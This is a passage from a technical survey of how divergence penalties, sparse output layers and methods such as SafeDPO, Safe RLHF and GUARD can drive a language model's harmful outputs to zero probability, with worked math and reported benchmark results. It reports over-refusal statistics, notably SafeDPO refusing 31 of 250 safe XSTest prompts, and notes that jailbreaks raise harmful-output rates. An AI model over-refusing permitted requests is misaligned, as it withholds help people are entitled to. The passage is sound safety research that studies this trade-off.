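where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum deletes every output with a reward of $\lambda - \beta$ or less. If it deletes nothing, $\lambda$ equals the average reward under the reference model, and otherwise $\lambda$ is at least that high. It is never higher than the best reward. So an output that scores $\beta$ or more below the reference model's average always goes, and an output that scores less than $\beta$ below the best one always stays.

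Suppose that the harmful set has probability $p$ under the reference model and scores $\Delta$ less than the safe outputs. Its probability at the optimum is then

$$q = p\left(1 - \frac{(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}\right)$$

or zero if this is negative. In the running example, $p = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 1$, so the harmful set vanishes once $\beta$ is 0.99 or less. At $\beta = 2$, about half of it remains. With the generator $(u-1)^2$, the same penalty is twice as strong, and the harmful set vanishes at $\beta = 0.495$.

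The optimal harmful probability $q$ can be exactly zero because restoring a deleted output reduces the penalty by only a limited amount per unit of probability. At $q = 0$, adding a little harmful probability reduces the penalty by $\beta/(1-p)$ per unit, or 0.101 at $\beta = 0.1$, but lowers the reward by 1 per unit. Under reverse KL, the reduction per unit grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero.

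Chi-squared can also remove harmful answers without removing acceptable ones that score slightly below the best. In the earlier case, helpful answers start with probability 0.5 and reward 1, refusals with probability 0.49 and reward 0.9, and harmful answers with probability 0.01 and reward 0. Any $\beta$ above 0.05 and up to 0.94 removes the harmful answers and keeps the refusals. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of helpful answers rises to 0.75 and that of refusals falls to 0.25. A cap on KL removed the harmful answers only when it was loose enough to remove the refusals as well.

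### Total variation: all or nothing

Total variation, with the generator $\frac{1}{2}|u-1|$, measures how much probability the policy has moved. Moving an amount $\varepsilon$ from an output to the best-scoring one increases the penalty by $\beta\varepsilon$ and the expected reward by $\varepsilon$ times the difference in their rewards. If the difference is more than $\beta$, each unit of probability moved improves the objective by the same amount, so the optimum moves all of it and leaves the output with exactly zero probability. If the difference is less than $\beta$, the output keeps exactly its reference probability. If the two are equal, any amount of movement is optimal.

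| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Chi-squared (with the factor ½) | Total variation | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0051 | 0.01 | 0.0061 |
| 1.2 | 0.0018 | 0.01 | 0.0044 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.0037 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The entries are the harmful probabilities in the running example. By this measure, total variation does as well as chi-squared at small $\beta$, but it protects far less against errors in the reward. In the earlier example, a reward model wrongly scores a worthless answer at 1 and everything else at 0, and the answer has a reference probability of 0.00001. At $\beta = 0.1$, chi-squared gives that answer a probability of 0.011%, while total variation gives it 100% because every other output scores more than $\beta$ below it.

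Chi-squared and reverse KL are two points on a continuous scale. Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes*, use a family of α-divergences in which $\alpha = 1$ is reverse KL and $\alpha = 2$ is chi-squared with the factor ½. (The f-DPO papers number the family differently.) For $\alpha > 1$ the slope at zero is $-1/(\alpha - 1)$, which is finite, and the optimum deletes the harmful set when

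$$\beta \le (\alpha - 1)(1-p)^{\alpha - 1}\,\Delta$$

In the running example, this limit on $\beta$ is 0.99 for $\alpha = 2$, 0.50 for $\alpha = 1.5$ and 0.010 for $\alpha = 1.01$, and it approaches 0 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At large penalty weights the choice of divergence hardly matters, since Belousov and Peters show that every smooth f-divergence then behaves like chi-squared. At $\beta = 10$, for example, the harmful probability is 0.0090 with chi-squared and 0.0091 with reverse KL.

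### Sequences of decisions and Tsallis entropy

Reinforcement learning researchers studied these thresholds before anyone applied them to language models. They usually work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus $\beta\,\phi(\pi(a|s))$ to the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, where $\phi$ falls as the action becomes more likely. Let $h(x) = x\,\phi(x)$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the action's value, which includes the rewards expected later. The optimal policy gives the action zero probability exactly when

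$$Q(s,a) \le \mu(s) - \beta\, h'(0)$$

where $\mu(s)$ makes the probabilities in state $s$ sum to 1. If $h'(0)$ is infinite, no action meets the condition. If it is finite, $\beta$ controls how many do. As $\beta$ falls to 0, only the best action in each state survives, and as $\beta$ grows, all actions become equally likely. Adding even a small multiple of Shannon entropy, the ordinary measure of how spread out a distribution is, makes $h'(0)$ infinite and removes every zero. χPO's added KL term has the same effect on chi-squared.

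When the actions are tokens, a threshold of this kind applies to each token, not to whole texts. A common first word has a high value because good answers can follow it, so it keeps a nonzero probability even if some harmful texts begin with it. To rule out those texts, the policy has to assign zero probability to a later token, one that nothing good can follow.

The best-known bonus with a finite slope is Tsallis entropy:

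$$S_q(\pi) = \frac{1 - \sum_a \pi(a)^q}{q - 1}$$

Here $q$ is an index, not the harmful probability. As $q$ approaches 1, the formula becomes Shannon entropy, and any $q$ above 1 allows zeros. At $q = 2$, Tsallis entropy is equivalent to a chi-squared penalty with a uniform reference model. Tsallis KL replaces the uniform reference with another policy. At $q = 2$, it equals the average of $(u-1)^2$, which is chi-squared without the factor ½.

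Li and colleagues object to softmax policies partly because these give terrible actions some probability, which "may result in an unsafe policy", but their experiments measured scores rather than safety. On four Atari games, Shannon entropy did worse than three sparse regularizers on every game except Breakout. In four simulated robot control tasks, Tsallis entropy consistently beat Shannon entropy at the same weight, while a cosine-based regularizer that had done best on two of the Atari games was unstable.

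In *General Munchausen Reinforcement Learning with Tsallis Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, however, Zhu, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) report that Tsallis entropy alone often did worse than existing methods. They got better results by adding a Tsallis KL penalty that ties each new policy to the previous one. This more than doubled the score of Tsallis entropy alone on over half of 35 Atari games. Compared with a method that uses ordinary KL, it at least roughly doubled the score on about ten of 20 games and scored slightly lower on three.

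Two of those three games are hard to explore, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the zeros may explain the losses. While an action has zero probability, the agent can't try it and find out that it was better than it seemed. An exact Tsallis KL penalty towards the previous policy would make the zero permanent, because giving the action any probability again would make the penalty infinite. Their practical algorithm only approximates this penalty.

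### Few uses in language-model tuning

Almost nobody seems to have used these regularizers to tune a language model's outputs. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) surveys uses of Tsallis entropy in AI, and its account of reinforcement learning includes no preference tuning. The closest example is *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2024), which uses Tsallis entropy with $q = 2$ to train a small network that picks the words of a prompt. The zeros stop the network from trying thousands of improbable words whose values it has overestimated. The language model that answers the prompt stays frozen, so all its outputs remain possible.

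Other recent papers, *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) and *EntmaxKV* (2026), handle long texts by putting the zeros in attention, the part of a network that sets how much each earlier token counts. A zero there gives an earlier token no weight, but every next token can still have positive probability.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* applies the chi-squared optimum to language models, but at generation time. Its algorithm samples $N$ answers from the reference model to estimate the threshold, draws $N$ more, and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds the threshold. It never accepts an answer below the threshold. But if it accepts none of the second $N$, it returns another answer from the reference model without checking it. In the running example with $\beta = 0.1$ and ten candidates, this fallback leaves a harmful probability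 of about $10^{-22}$ instead of zero.

### What training does to a softmax network

Consider training a softmax network on the chi-squared objective, with exact gradients and a free logit for each output. In the running example at $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum gives harmful outputs zero probability. Near zero, each gradient step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the harmful probability by about

$$-2\eta\left(\Delta - \frac{\beta}{1-p}\right) q^2 \approx -1.8\,\eta\, q^2$$

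The probability therefore falls like $1/t$, nearly as fast as it does with no penalty. At $\eta = 1$ it takes about 1.2 million steps to reach $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$, the value at the reverse KL optimum. Chi-squared's exact zero makes the network safer than the reverse KL optimum only if training runs longer than that.

Belousov and Peters instead calculate the optimal policy's probabilities on a batch of samples, then fit a parametric policy by weighting each sample. A deleted output gets a weight of zero, so the fit lowers its probability only by raising the probabilities of other outputs. With a softmax, the deleted output's probability again falls like $1/t$.

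### Sparsemax and entmax

*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduced sparsemax, which returns the probability distribution nearest to the logits. If the logits already form a distribution, sparsemax returns them unchanged, so a sparsemax layer can represent any distribution over tokens, including one with zeros.

The calculation subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every logit and replaces negative results with 0. To find $\tau$, it sorts the logits from high to low as $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, \dots$ and takes the largest $k$ for which $1 + k z_{(k)}$ exceeds the sum of the top $k$ logits. The threshold is that sum minus 1, divided by $k$.

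da Costa and Modenesi give an example with seven logits: 2.5, 1.8, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and −1.0. For $k = 2$, $1 + 2 \times 1.8 = 4.6$ exceeds $2.5 + 1.8 = 4.3$. For $k = 3$, $1 + 3 \times 1.0 = 4$ doesn't exceed 5.3. So two tokens survive, and the threshold is $(4.3 - 1)/2 = 1.65$.

| Logit | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.489 | 0.733 | 0.85 |
| 1.8 | 0.243 | 0.256 | 0.15 |
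| 1.0 | 0.109 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.066 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.049 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.0 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column belongs to entmax, a family that Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, built from Tsallis entropy:

$$p_i = \max\bigl(0,\ (\alpha - 1) z_i - \tau\bigr)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

In the $\alpha$-entmax family, softmax is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and sparsemax is the case $\alpha = 2$. Any token whose logit is $1/(\alpha - 1)$ or more below the top one gets zero probability. This threshold gap is 1 for sparsemax, 2 for 1.5-entmax and 5 for $\alpha = 1.2$.

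### Training a model that can delete the right answer

Language models usually learn by minimizing the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token. If an output layer gives that token zero probability, the loss is infinite. Martins and Astudillo point out that a single such token makes the probability of the entire training set zero.

Adding a small constant to every probability makes the loss finite but doesn't solve the problem. Once sparsemax has deleted a token, small changes in the logits leave its probability at 0, so the gradient is zero and gives training no direction for bringing the token back.

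Martins and Astudillo instead designed a loss whose gradient with respect to the logits is the model's distribution minus the correct one, as it is for softmax with the log-loss. Suppose the third token in the example is correct. Sparsemax gives it zero probability, but the loss is 1.52 rather than infinite, and the gradient is 0.85, 0.15 and −1 for the first three logits and 0 for the others. One gradient descent step of size 0.5 changes those three logits to 2.075, 1.725 and 1.5, which raises the third token's probability from 0 to 0.067.

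Entmax has a loss of the same kind, and both are Fenchel-Young losses. They are still used, for instance in a recommendation system described in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Sequential Recommendations with Sparse Prior-Regularized Objective* (2026).

These losses reach zero at a finite gap, when the correct token's logit is at least $1/(\alpha - 1)$ above all the others. A trained network with finite weights can therefore give tokens exactly zero probability, which softmax never allows. The drawback for safety is that the loss stops lowering a wrong token's logit once the token's probability is zero. That logit may be just below the threshold, where a slightly different prompt or a little more fine-tuning could make the token possible again.

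Tuning on rewards is harder because no correct token supplies the gradient. A policy-gradient method learns from the outputs the model samples, and the model never samples an output with zero probability. DPO compares logarithms of probabilities, so its loss is infinite when a chosen answer has zero probability.

### How many outputs the zeros remove

Peters and colleagues tested entmax in small translation models. In German-to-English translation with a vocabulary of 17,993 word pieces, 1.5-entmax gave nonzero probability to an average of 16 word pieces at each step, and sparsemax to about 8. Models using 1.5-entmax also translated better than those using softmax for all six combinations of language and direction.

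They also trained models to inflect words, such as turning "draw" into its past participle. For that word, the best model could produce exactly three outputs, including "drawn" and "drawed". In the setting with more training data, an ordinary search found every possible output for 87% of the validation words. Unlike sampling, a complete list proves that every other output has zero probability.

No such list exists for open-ended text. *Sparse Text Generation* fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 using entmax. On Wikipedia text, the model kept an average of 2,532 of its 50,257 tokens at each step and gave the other 95% zero probability. Yet even a model that kept only ten tokens at each step could write $10^{200}$ different texts of 200 tokens. A developer can run the model over one text to check whether the model can produce it, but can't do this for every harmful text.

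Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is the exponential of the average log-loss, so it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to any token in the test text. To avoid this, the researchers added a small constant to each probability. On this adjusted score, where lower is better, entmax was about as good as softmax on two of three datasets (13.23 against 13.29 on the larger Wikipedia set) and worse on the third. Entmax has to be used during both training and generation, because applying it only at generation time to a model trained with the log-loss raised the score to 20.69. The researchers did not measure harmful outputs in any of these experiments.

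### When the reward is wrong

A threshold on rewards deletes what the reward model scores low, whether or not it is harmful. Suppose that the reward model underrates some harmless but blunt answers and overrates a tenth of the harmful ones. The last three columns give the optimal policies at $\beta = 0.5$, with chi-squared in the form with the factor ½:

| Output | Reward | Reference | Chi-squared | Total variation | Reverse KL |
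|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | 1 | 0.6 | 0.709 | 0.629 | 0.702 |
| Refusals | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.290 | 0.37 | 0.290 |
| Blunt but harmless answers | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.0047 |
| Harmful answers, scored correctly | 0 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0.0014 |
| Harmful answers, scored too high | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00098 | 0.001 | 0.00096 |

Chi-squared and total variation give zero probability to the harmful answers that the reward model scores low, but also to the blunt answers. The overrated harmful answers keep almost all of their probability under all three regularizers, so the total harmful probability is still about 0.1% under chi-squared and total variation. Lowering $\beta$ is a poor remedy because, under chi-squared, the refusals reach zero probability at $\beta = 0.12$, while the overrated harmful answers don't reach it until $\beta = 0.06$. If those harmful answers had a score of 1,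 they would keep nonzero probability at any $\beta$, as they do under reverse KL.

Even with correct rewards, chi-squared is least reliable at deleting harmful outputs on the prompts where the reference model is most likely to produce them. Its threshold depends on the reference model's average reward for the prompt, and a successful jailbreak lowers that average. If a jailbreak raises the harmful probability to 0.9 under the reference model, with the running example's rewards, the chi-squared optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ produces harmful outputs 72% of the time. The rate is 55% under reverse KL and zero under total variation, where deletion depends on how an output's reward compares with the best output's, regardless of how common either output is. Chi-squared would delete the harmful outputs on that prompt only if $\beta$ were 0.1 or less, which is low enough to delete every refusal in the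 table above.

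## SafeDPO: a hard safety constraint turned into a training loss

Chi-squared and total variation penalties give an output zero probability only when its reward is low enough. A developer who can identify harmful outputs can instead require the policy to give each of them zero probability. The KL penalty can then stay, because the requirement produces the zeros regardless of the penalty's slope. SafeDPO turns this requirement into a loss on pairs of answers. The optimal policy under this loss gives harmful answers exactly zero probability, but a softmax network only approaches zero, and the loss directly pushes down the probability of a harmful answer only if that answer is in the data.

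### A limit on average harm

Most earlier methods limit harm on average. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request may be a harmful one. An answer counts as harmful if its cost $c(y)$ is above zero. The training problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[c(y)] \le d$$

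Training alternates between updating the language model and adjusting a multiplier $\lambda$, which sets how heavily the cost $c$ is penalized. For any finite $\lambda$, the best policy is the usual KL optimum with the reward $r - \lambda c$, so every harmful output stays possible.

If we reverse the rewards of the running example, so that harmful answers have a helpfulness reward of 1 and safe ones 0, the unconstrained optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ gives a harmful answer 99.6% of the time. We then assign a cost of 1 to harmful answers and 0 to safe ones, and limit the average cost to 0.001. The multiplier is then 1.23, and the harmful probability is exactly 0.001, the most the limit allows.

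Negative costs weaken the limit further. If safe answers have a cost of −5 and harmful ones a cost of 5, a policy that gives harmful answers half the time has an average cost of 0. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

If costs can't be negative and the limit is zero, the average constraint does forbid every harmful output, but no finite multiplier enforces it. Safe RLHF's training procedure wouldn't get there even with an infinite one. It splits the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the cost and divides the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$, which makes the optimum proportional to

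$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{r(y) - \lambda c(y)}{1 + \lambda}\right)$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the exponent approaches $-2c(y)/\beta$, which is finite. In the reversed example, the harmful probability never falls below about $2 \times 10^{-11}$.

Later methods changed how the constraint is enforced or what it limits. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) applies the constrained approach to DPO, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other variants. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average cost.

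### A reward of minus infinity

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, go back to the strict requirement that $c(y) \le 0$ for every output the policy can produce. They keep the helpfulness reward for safe outputs and replace it with minus infinity for harmful ones. The KL optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)\,/\,Z_{\text{safe}} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is harmful} \end{cases}$$

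where $Z_{\text{safe}}$ sums over the safe outputs only. When all safe outputs have the same reward, this is the deletion policy from the running example.

Which outputs get zero probability no longer depends on $\beta$, on the reward gap or on how often the reference model gives harmful answers. On the earlier jailbreak prompt, where chi-squared at $\beta = 0.5$ left harmful answers common, their probability at this optimum is zero. Blunt but harmless answers remain possible, because a low reward makes a safe answer rarer but doesn't reduce its probability to zero. The reference model only has to give safe outputs a total probability of at least some $\delta > 0$ on every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this condition mild, since the model can always refuse.

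Since every softmax network would score minus infinity on this objective, SafeDPO goes through preferences instead, as DPO does.

### Keep, swap or discard

Suppose that raters judged answers by the new reward. Between two safe answers they would choose as before. Between a safe and a harmful answer the reward gap is infinite, so under the Bradley-Terry model they would always choose the safe one. Nobody needs to collect these judgments. Existing helpfulness comparisons, with a label for each answer that marks it as safe or harmful, are enough to reconstruct them:

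| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | What SafeDPO does with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps it |
| Safe | Harmful | Keeps it |
| Harmful | Safe | Swaps it, so that the safe answer is the chosen one |
| Harmful | Harmful | Discards it |

In the last case, the preference is undefined because both rewards are minus infinity. Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss on the relabeled pairs equals the loss on the preferences that the new reward would generate.

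They then add a margin $\Delta \ge 0$ to pairs of a safe and a harmful answer. With $h$ again for the amount by which training has widened the log-ratio between the chosen and rejected answers, the loss for such a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(\beta h - \Delta)$$

When both answers are safe, the margin disappears and the loss is the same as DPO's. SafeDPO needs no reward model, cost model or sampling during training. In the main comparison, it took 1,388 seconds, while Safe RLHF, with its two extra models, took about 35,200.

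### How large a finite penalty would have to be

To connect the infinite penalty to ordinary training objectives, Kim and colleagues study a finite one. They subtract a constant $C$ from the reward of every harmful output and ask how large $C$ must be to bring the total harmful probability down to $\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, it is enough that

$$C \ \ge\ (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

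The first term covers the worst case, in which harmful answers have the highest reward and safe ones the lowest. The second depends on how often the reference model is safe. The third grows like $\beta \ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which is the same $2.3\beta$ per tenfold reduction in harm as before. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound gives:

| Target harmful probability $\varepsilon$ | Penalty if the reference model is safe 99% of the time | Penalty if it is safe 10% of the time |
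|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1.92 | 2.60 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 3.30 | 3.98 |
| $10^{-100}$ | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

The 1.23 in the first row is also the multiplier in the reversed running example, where the bound holds with equality. So a modest penalty makes harm extremely rare at the optimum, but no finite penalty makes it impossible. The penalized optimum has the same proportions among safe answers as the ideal policy, so the two differ only in the harmful probability that remains.

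The first two formulas in the appendix's proof of the lemma have the wrong exponent. They use $r/\beta - C$, which divides only the reward by $\beta$. The penalty is part of the reward, so the exponent should be $(r - C)/\beta$. The later lines of the proof and the final bound use the correct form, as does *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), so the lemma still holds. At $\beta = 0.1$, using the incorrect exponent would overestimate the necessary penalty tenfold, giving 12.3 instead of 1.23 in the first row.

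### Training towards an infinite gap

In SafeDPO's relabeled data, a safe answer always beats a harmful one, so the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows, without ever reaching a minimum. SafeDPO relies on this effect of unanimous labels, which is a defect in DPO.

Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. A softmax network never reaches those policies, so in practice the margin matters through its effect on the path training takes. Each pair's gradient has the weight $\sigma(\Delta - \beta h)$, which starts at 0.5 without a margin and at 0.99995 with $\Delta = 10$. With this margin and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.5 only when $h$ reaches 100. By then the ratio of the safe answer's probability to the harmful one's is $e^{100}$ times its starting value. In the earlier two-answer example, with one adjustable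 logit per answer, 1,000 steps at $\beta = 0.1$ leave a harmful probability of $3 \times 10^{-15}$ without the margin and less than $10^{-54}$ with it.

The proof also assumes that the safety labels are never wrong. If the labels of the safe and harmful answers are swapped in 1% of comparisons, the best gap is finite and the margin changes the optimum. In the same example, the harmful probability at the optimum is about $10^{-22}$ with no margin and $5 \times 10^{-66}$ with $\Delta = 10$.

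Kim and colleagues suggest applying the same recipe to other losses, including IPO, and state that the guarantees carry over. But the most important guarantee, that harmful answers end up with zero probability, can't hold for IPO. Its loss is lowest at a finite gap, so even with perfect labels the harmful answer would keep a positive probability at the optimum.

A larger problem is that the theory compares policies over all possible outputs, but SafeDPO's loss, like DPO's, doesn't directly control harmful answers absent from the data.

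SafeDPO discards pairs in which both answers are harmful, so it loses the most pairs on the prompts where the model is most often harmful. If a model generates both answers independently and is harmful 1% of the time, only one pair in 10,000 has two harmful answers. On a prompt where it is harmful 90% of the time, 81% of pairs do. Another 18% contain one safe and one harmful answer, and only these train the model to make harmful answers less likely relative to safe ones. The loss has no direct effect on a harmful answer that appears only in discarded pairs. Nguyen and colleagues defend the discarding by arguing that the optimal policy gives both answers a probability near zero, so their order doesn't matter. That is true at the optimum, but the model may still give either answer often during training.

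In a later comparison, Cherednichenko and Klypa found that preferred responses became markedly less likely as they trained Gemma-2 with either SafeDPO or DPO. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which constrains each training example separately, used SafeDPO as a baseline for Llama2-7b. On test data, SafeDPO's likelihoods had heavy tails for both preferred and rejected responses, meaning that some responses had likelihoods far from the typical value.

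### How much harm remained in the experiments

Kim and colleagues trained and tested on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training entries, each with two answers, a helpfulness comparison and safety labels. They started from a version of Alpaca-7B that they had fine-tuned on the same dataset, and used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 10$. Each trained model gave one response per test prompt, and a separate cost model and GPT-4 judged whether the responses were harmless.

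They also used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Many of the safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game, resemble unsafe requests. GPT-5.1 judged the responses to XSTest. Over-refusal is the share of safe prompts that a model refuses fully or partly.

| Training method | Harmless, by cost model | Harmless, by GPT-4 | Harmless on XSTest's unsafe prompts | Over-refusal on XSTest |
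|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 37.6% | 43.4% | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen answer is harmful | 49.8% | 58.7% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 75.7% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 4% |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 12.4% |

The second row shows that removing bad examples isn't enough. SafeDPO does much better because it also trains on the swapped pairs, which lowers the probability of harmful answers. Even without the margin, it was about as harmless as Safe RLHF. Adding the margin to DPO trained on harmlessness labels raised its harmlessness, as scored by the cost model, from 76.8% to 93.9%. The margin can therefore account for much of the harmlessness gap between that method and SafeDPO, although SafeDPO was still more helpful according to the reward model.

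The two 100% figures don't establish that the probability of a harmful response is zero. GPT-4 judged none of SafeDPO's 798 responses harmful, which puts a 95% upper limit of 0.37% on the average harmful rate. The cost model flagged 25 of the same responses, or 3.1%, so the judges' disagreement is much larger than the sampling uncertainty. On XSTest, SafeDPO gave no harmful responses to 200 unsafe prompts, for an upper limit of about 1.5% by the $3/n$ rule. A single response per prompt is also weak evidence about rare answers, as the repeated sampling by Angell and colleagues showed.

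Human raters were stricter than GPT-4. Five annotators judged two responses from each model to 100 of the test questions. They labeled 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe, against 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the starting model. The difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF is about two responses in 200, well within sampling error. The annotators still found harm in nearly 6% of SafeDPO's responses, although its theoretical optimum produces no harmful ones.

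They also rated only 49.9% of SafeDPO's responses helpful, compared with 86.8% for the starting model. Part of this gap comes from the rating instructions, which counted an answer as unhelpful if it declined a harmful request and offered better advice. GPT-4, however, gave SafeDPO the highest helpfulness score. In the examples Kim and colleagues examined, GPT-4 often marked harmful answers as unhelpful even when they answered the question directly.

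### Where the extra refusals come from

SafeDPO refused 31 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and Safe RLHF refused 8. Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's higher refusal rate to the hard constraint, and on their conference poster they describe the result as strict safety "at the cost of conservativeness".

However, the constraint itself doesn't require these refusals. Advice about a video game is a safe answer, so the ideal policy keeps it. On a prompt where nearly all the reference model's answers are safe, the constraint removes almost nothing, and the optimum is almost the same as under the KL penalty alone. The refusals more likely arise because training on one prompt changes weights that the model also uses for others. The loss keeps lowering the probability of harmful answers to dangerous prompts long after they have become rare, which can also make harmless answers to similar-looking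 prompts less likely.

Cherednichenko and Klypa also found this trade-off in tests on eight model families. SafeDPO and DPO were both among the best methods at preventing harmful answers, and they had the same side effects. They may have behaved so similarly because the DPO runs used pairs built from the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Successors in 2026

In Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO), Nguyen and colleagues derive a family of losses from the finite penalty $C$. One has the same formula as SafeDPO's loss with $\Delta = C$, so the margin can be read as the penalty. If the pairs keep their original helpfulness labels and raters sometimes disagree, the optimum of that loss has a finite gap, and harmful answers remain possible. In the reversed running example, a penalty of 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ leaves a harmful probability of about $8 \times 10^{-42}$. Swapping the labels makes the safe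 answer win every time, which removes the finite optimum, so training pushes the harmful probability towards zero without limit.

In practice BSO also swaps and discards pairs, because a very large $C$ makes training numerically unstable. In tests on a model with half a billion parameters, using penalties from 5 to 50, a penalty of 30 worked best, and at 40 or more the model became more harmful. The lemma implies the opposite, since a larger penalty always lowers the harmful probability at the optimum. Similarly, a margin of 50 made SafeDPO's answers less helpful. Kim and colleagues explain that a very large margin keeps the gradient at nearly full strength on every pair of a safe and a harmful answer, which can make the model's text degenerate. They recommend margins up to 10.

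*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each category of harm its own adaptive margin, because a model trained with one safety score for all harms can look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a few categories.

Suan, the method Cherednichenko and Klypa propose, keeps the rejected answer's probability above zero by adding a term that pulls the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers back towards the reference model. As the rejected answer becomes less likely, the push from the preference fades while the pull approaches a constant strength, so the loss is lowest at a finite gap. In their tests, Suan came close to DPO's harmlessness without the extra refusals or the loss of quality.

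## GUARD: fine-tuning combined with rejection of bad outputs

SafeDPO's ideal policy gives harmful answers zero probability, but no softmax network can match it exactly. A program that checks each finished answer and discards the bad ones can reach exact zero. GUARD combines this kind of rejection with fine-tuning to make rejections rare. It comes from *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, a different group from SafeDPO's.

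### The closest distribution that never fails the check

Let $b(y)$ be a yes-or-no check that returns 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for any other. GUARD's target is the reference model conditioned on passing the check:

$$g(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, b(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, b(y)$$

Here $Z$ is the chance that an output from the reference model passes. In the running example, $Z$ is 0.99 and $g$ is the deletion policy, whose KL divergence from the reference model is 0.01 nats.

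Many other distributions never fail the check, including one that always gives the same refusal. Of all of them, $g$ has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. To see this, take any policy $\pi$ that never fails. On every output it can produce, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = Z\,g(y)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{Z\,g(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, g) - \ln Z$$

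The last term is the same for every such policy, and the first is zero only when $\pi$ equals $g$. Since $-\ln Z$ is also $\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the divergence from $\pi$ to the reference model is the divergence from $\pi$ to $g$ plus the divergence from $g$ to the reference model.

*I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszar, 1975) calls the closest member of a convex set of distributions the I-projection, or information projection, and compares this sum to Pythagoras' theorem, with KL in place of squared distance. It also shows that the projection gives an output zero probability only if every member of the set at a finite KL from the reference model does too. The projection therefore removes only the outputs that the constraint forces it to remove, which is consistent with the earlier finding that a positive limit on average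 harm removes none.

The simplest way to sample from $g$ is to draw whole outputs from the reference model until one passes. The chance that this returns $y$ on attempt $n$ is $(1-Z)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,b(y)$, and summing over $n$ gives exactly $g(y)$. The average number of attempts is $1/Z$, so sampling takes more compute when passing outputs are rarer, as *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes. The average is 1.01 attempts in the running example and ten for the earlier jailbreak prompt, where the reference model is harmful 90% of the time.

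### Removing tokens instead of whole outputs

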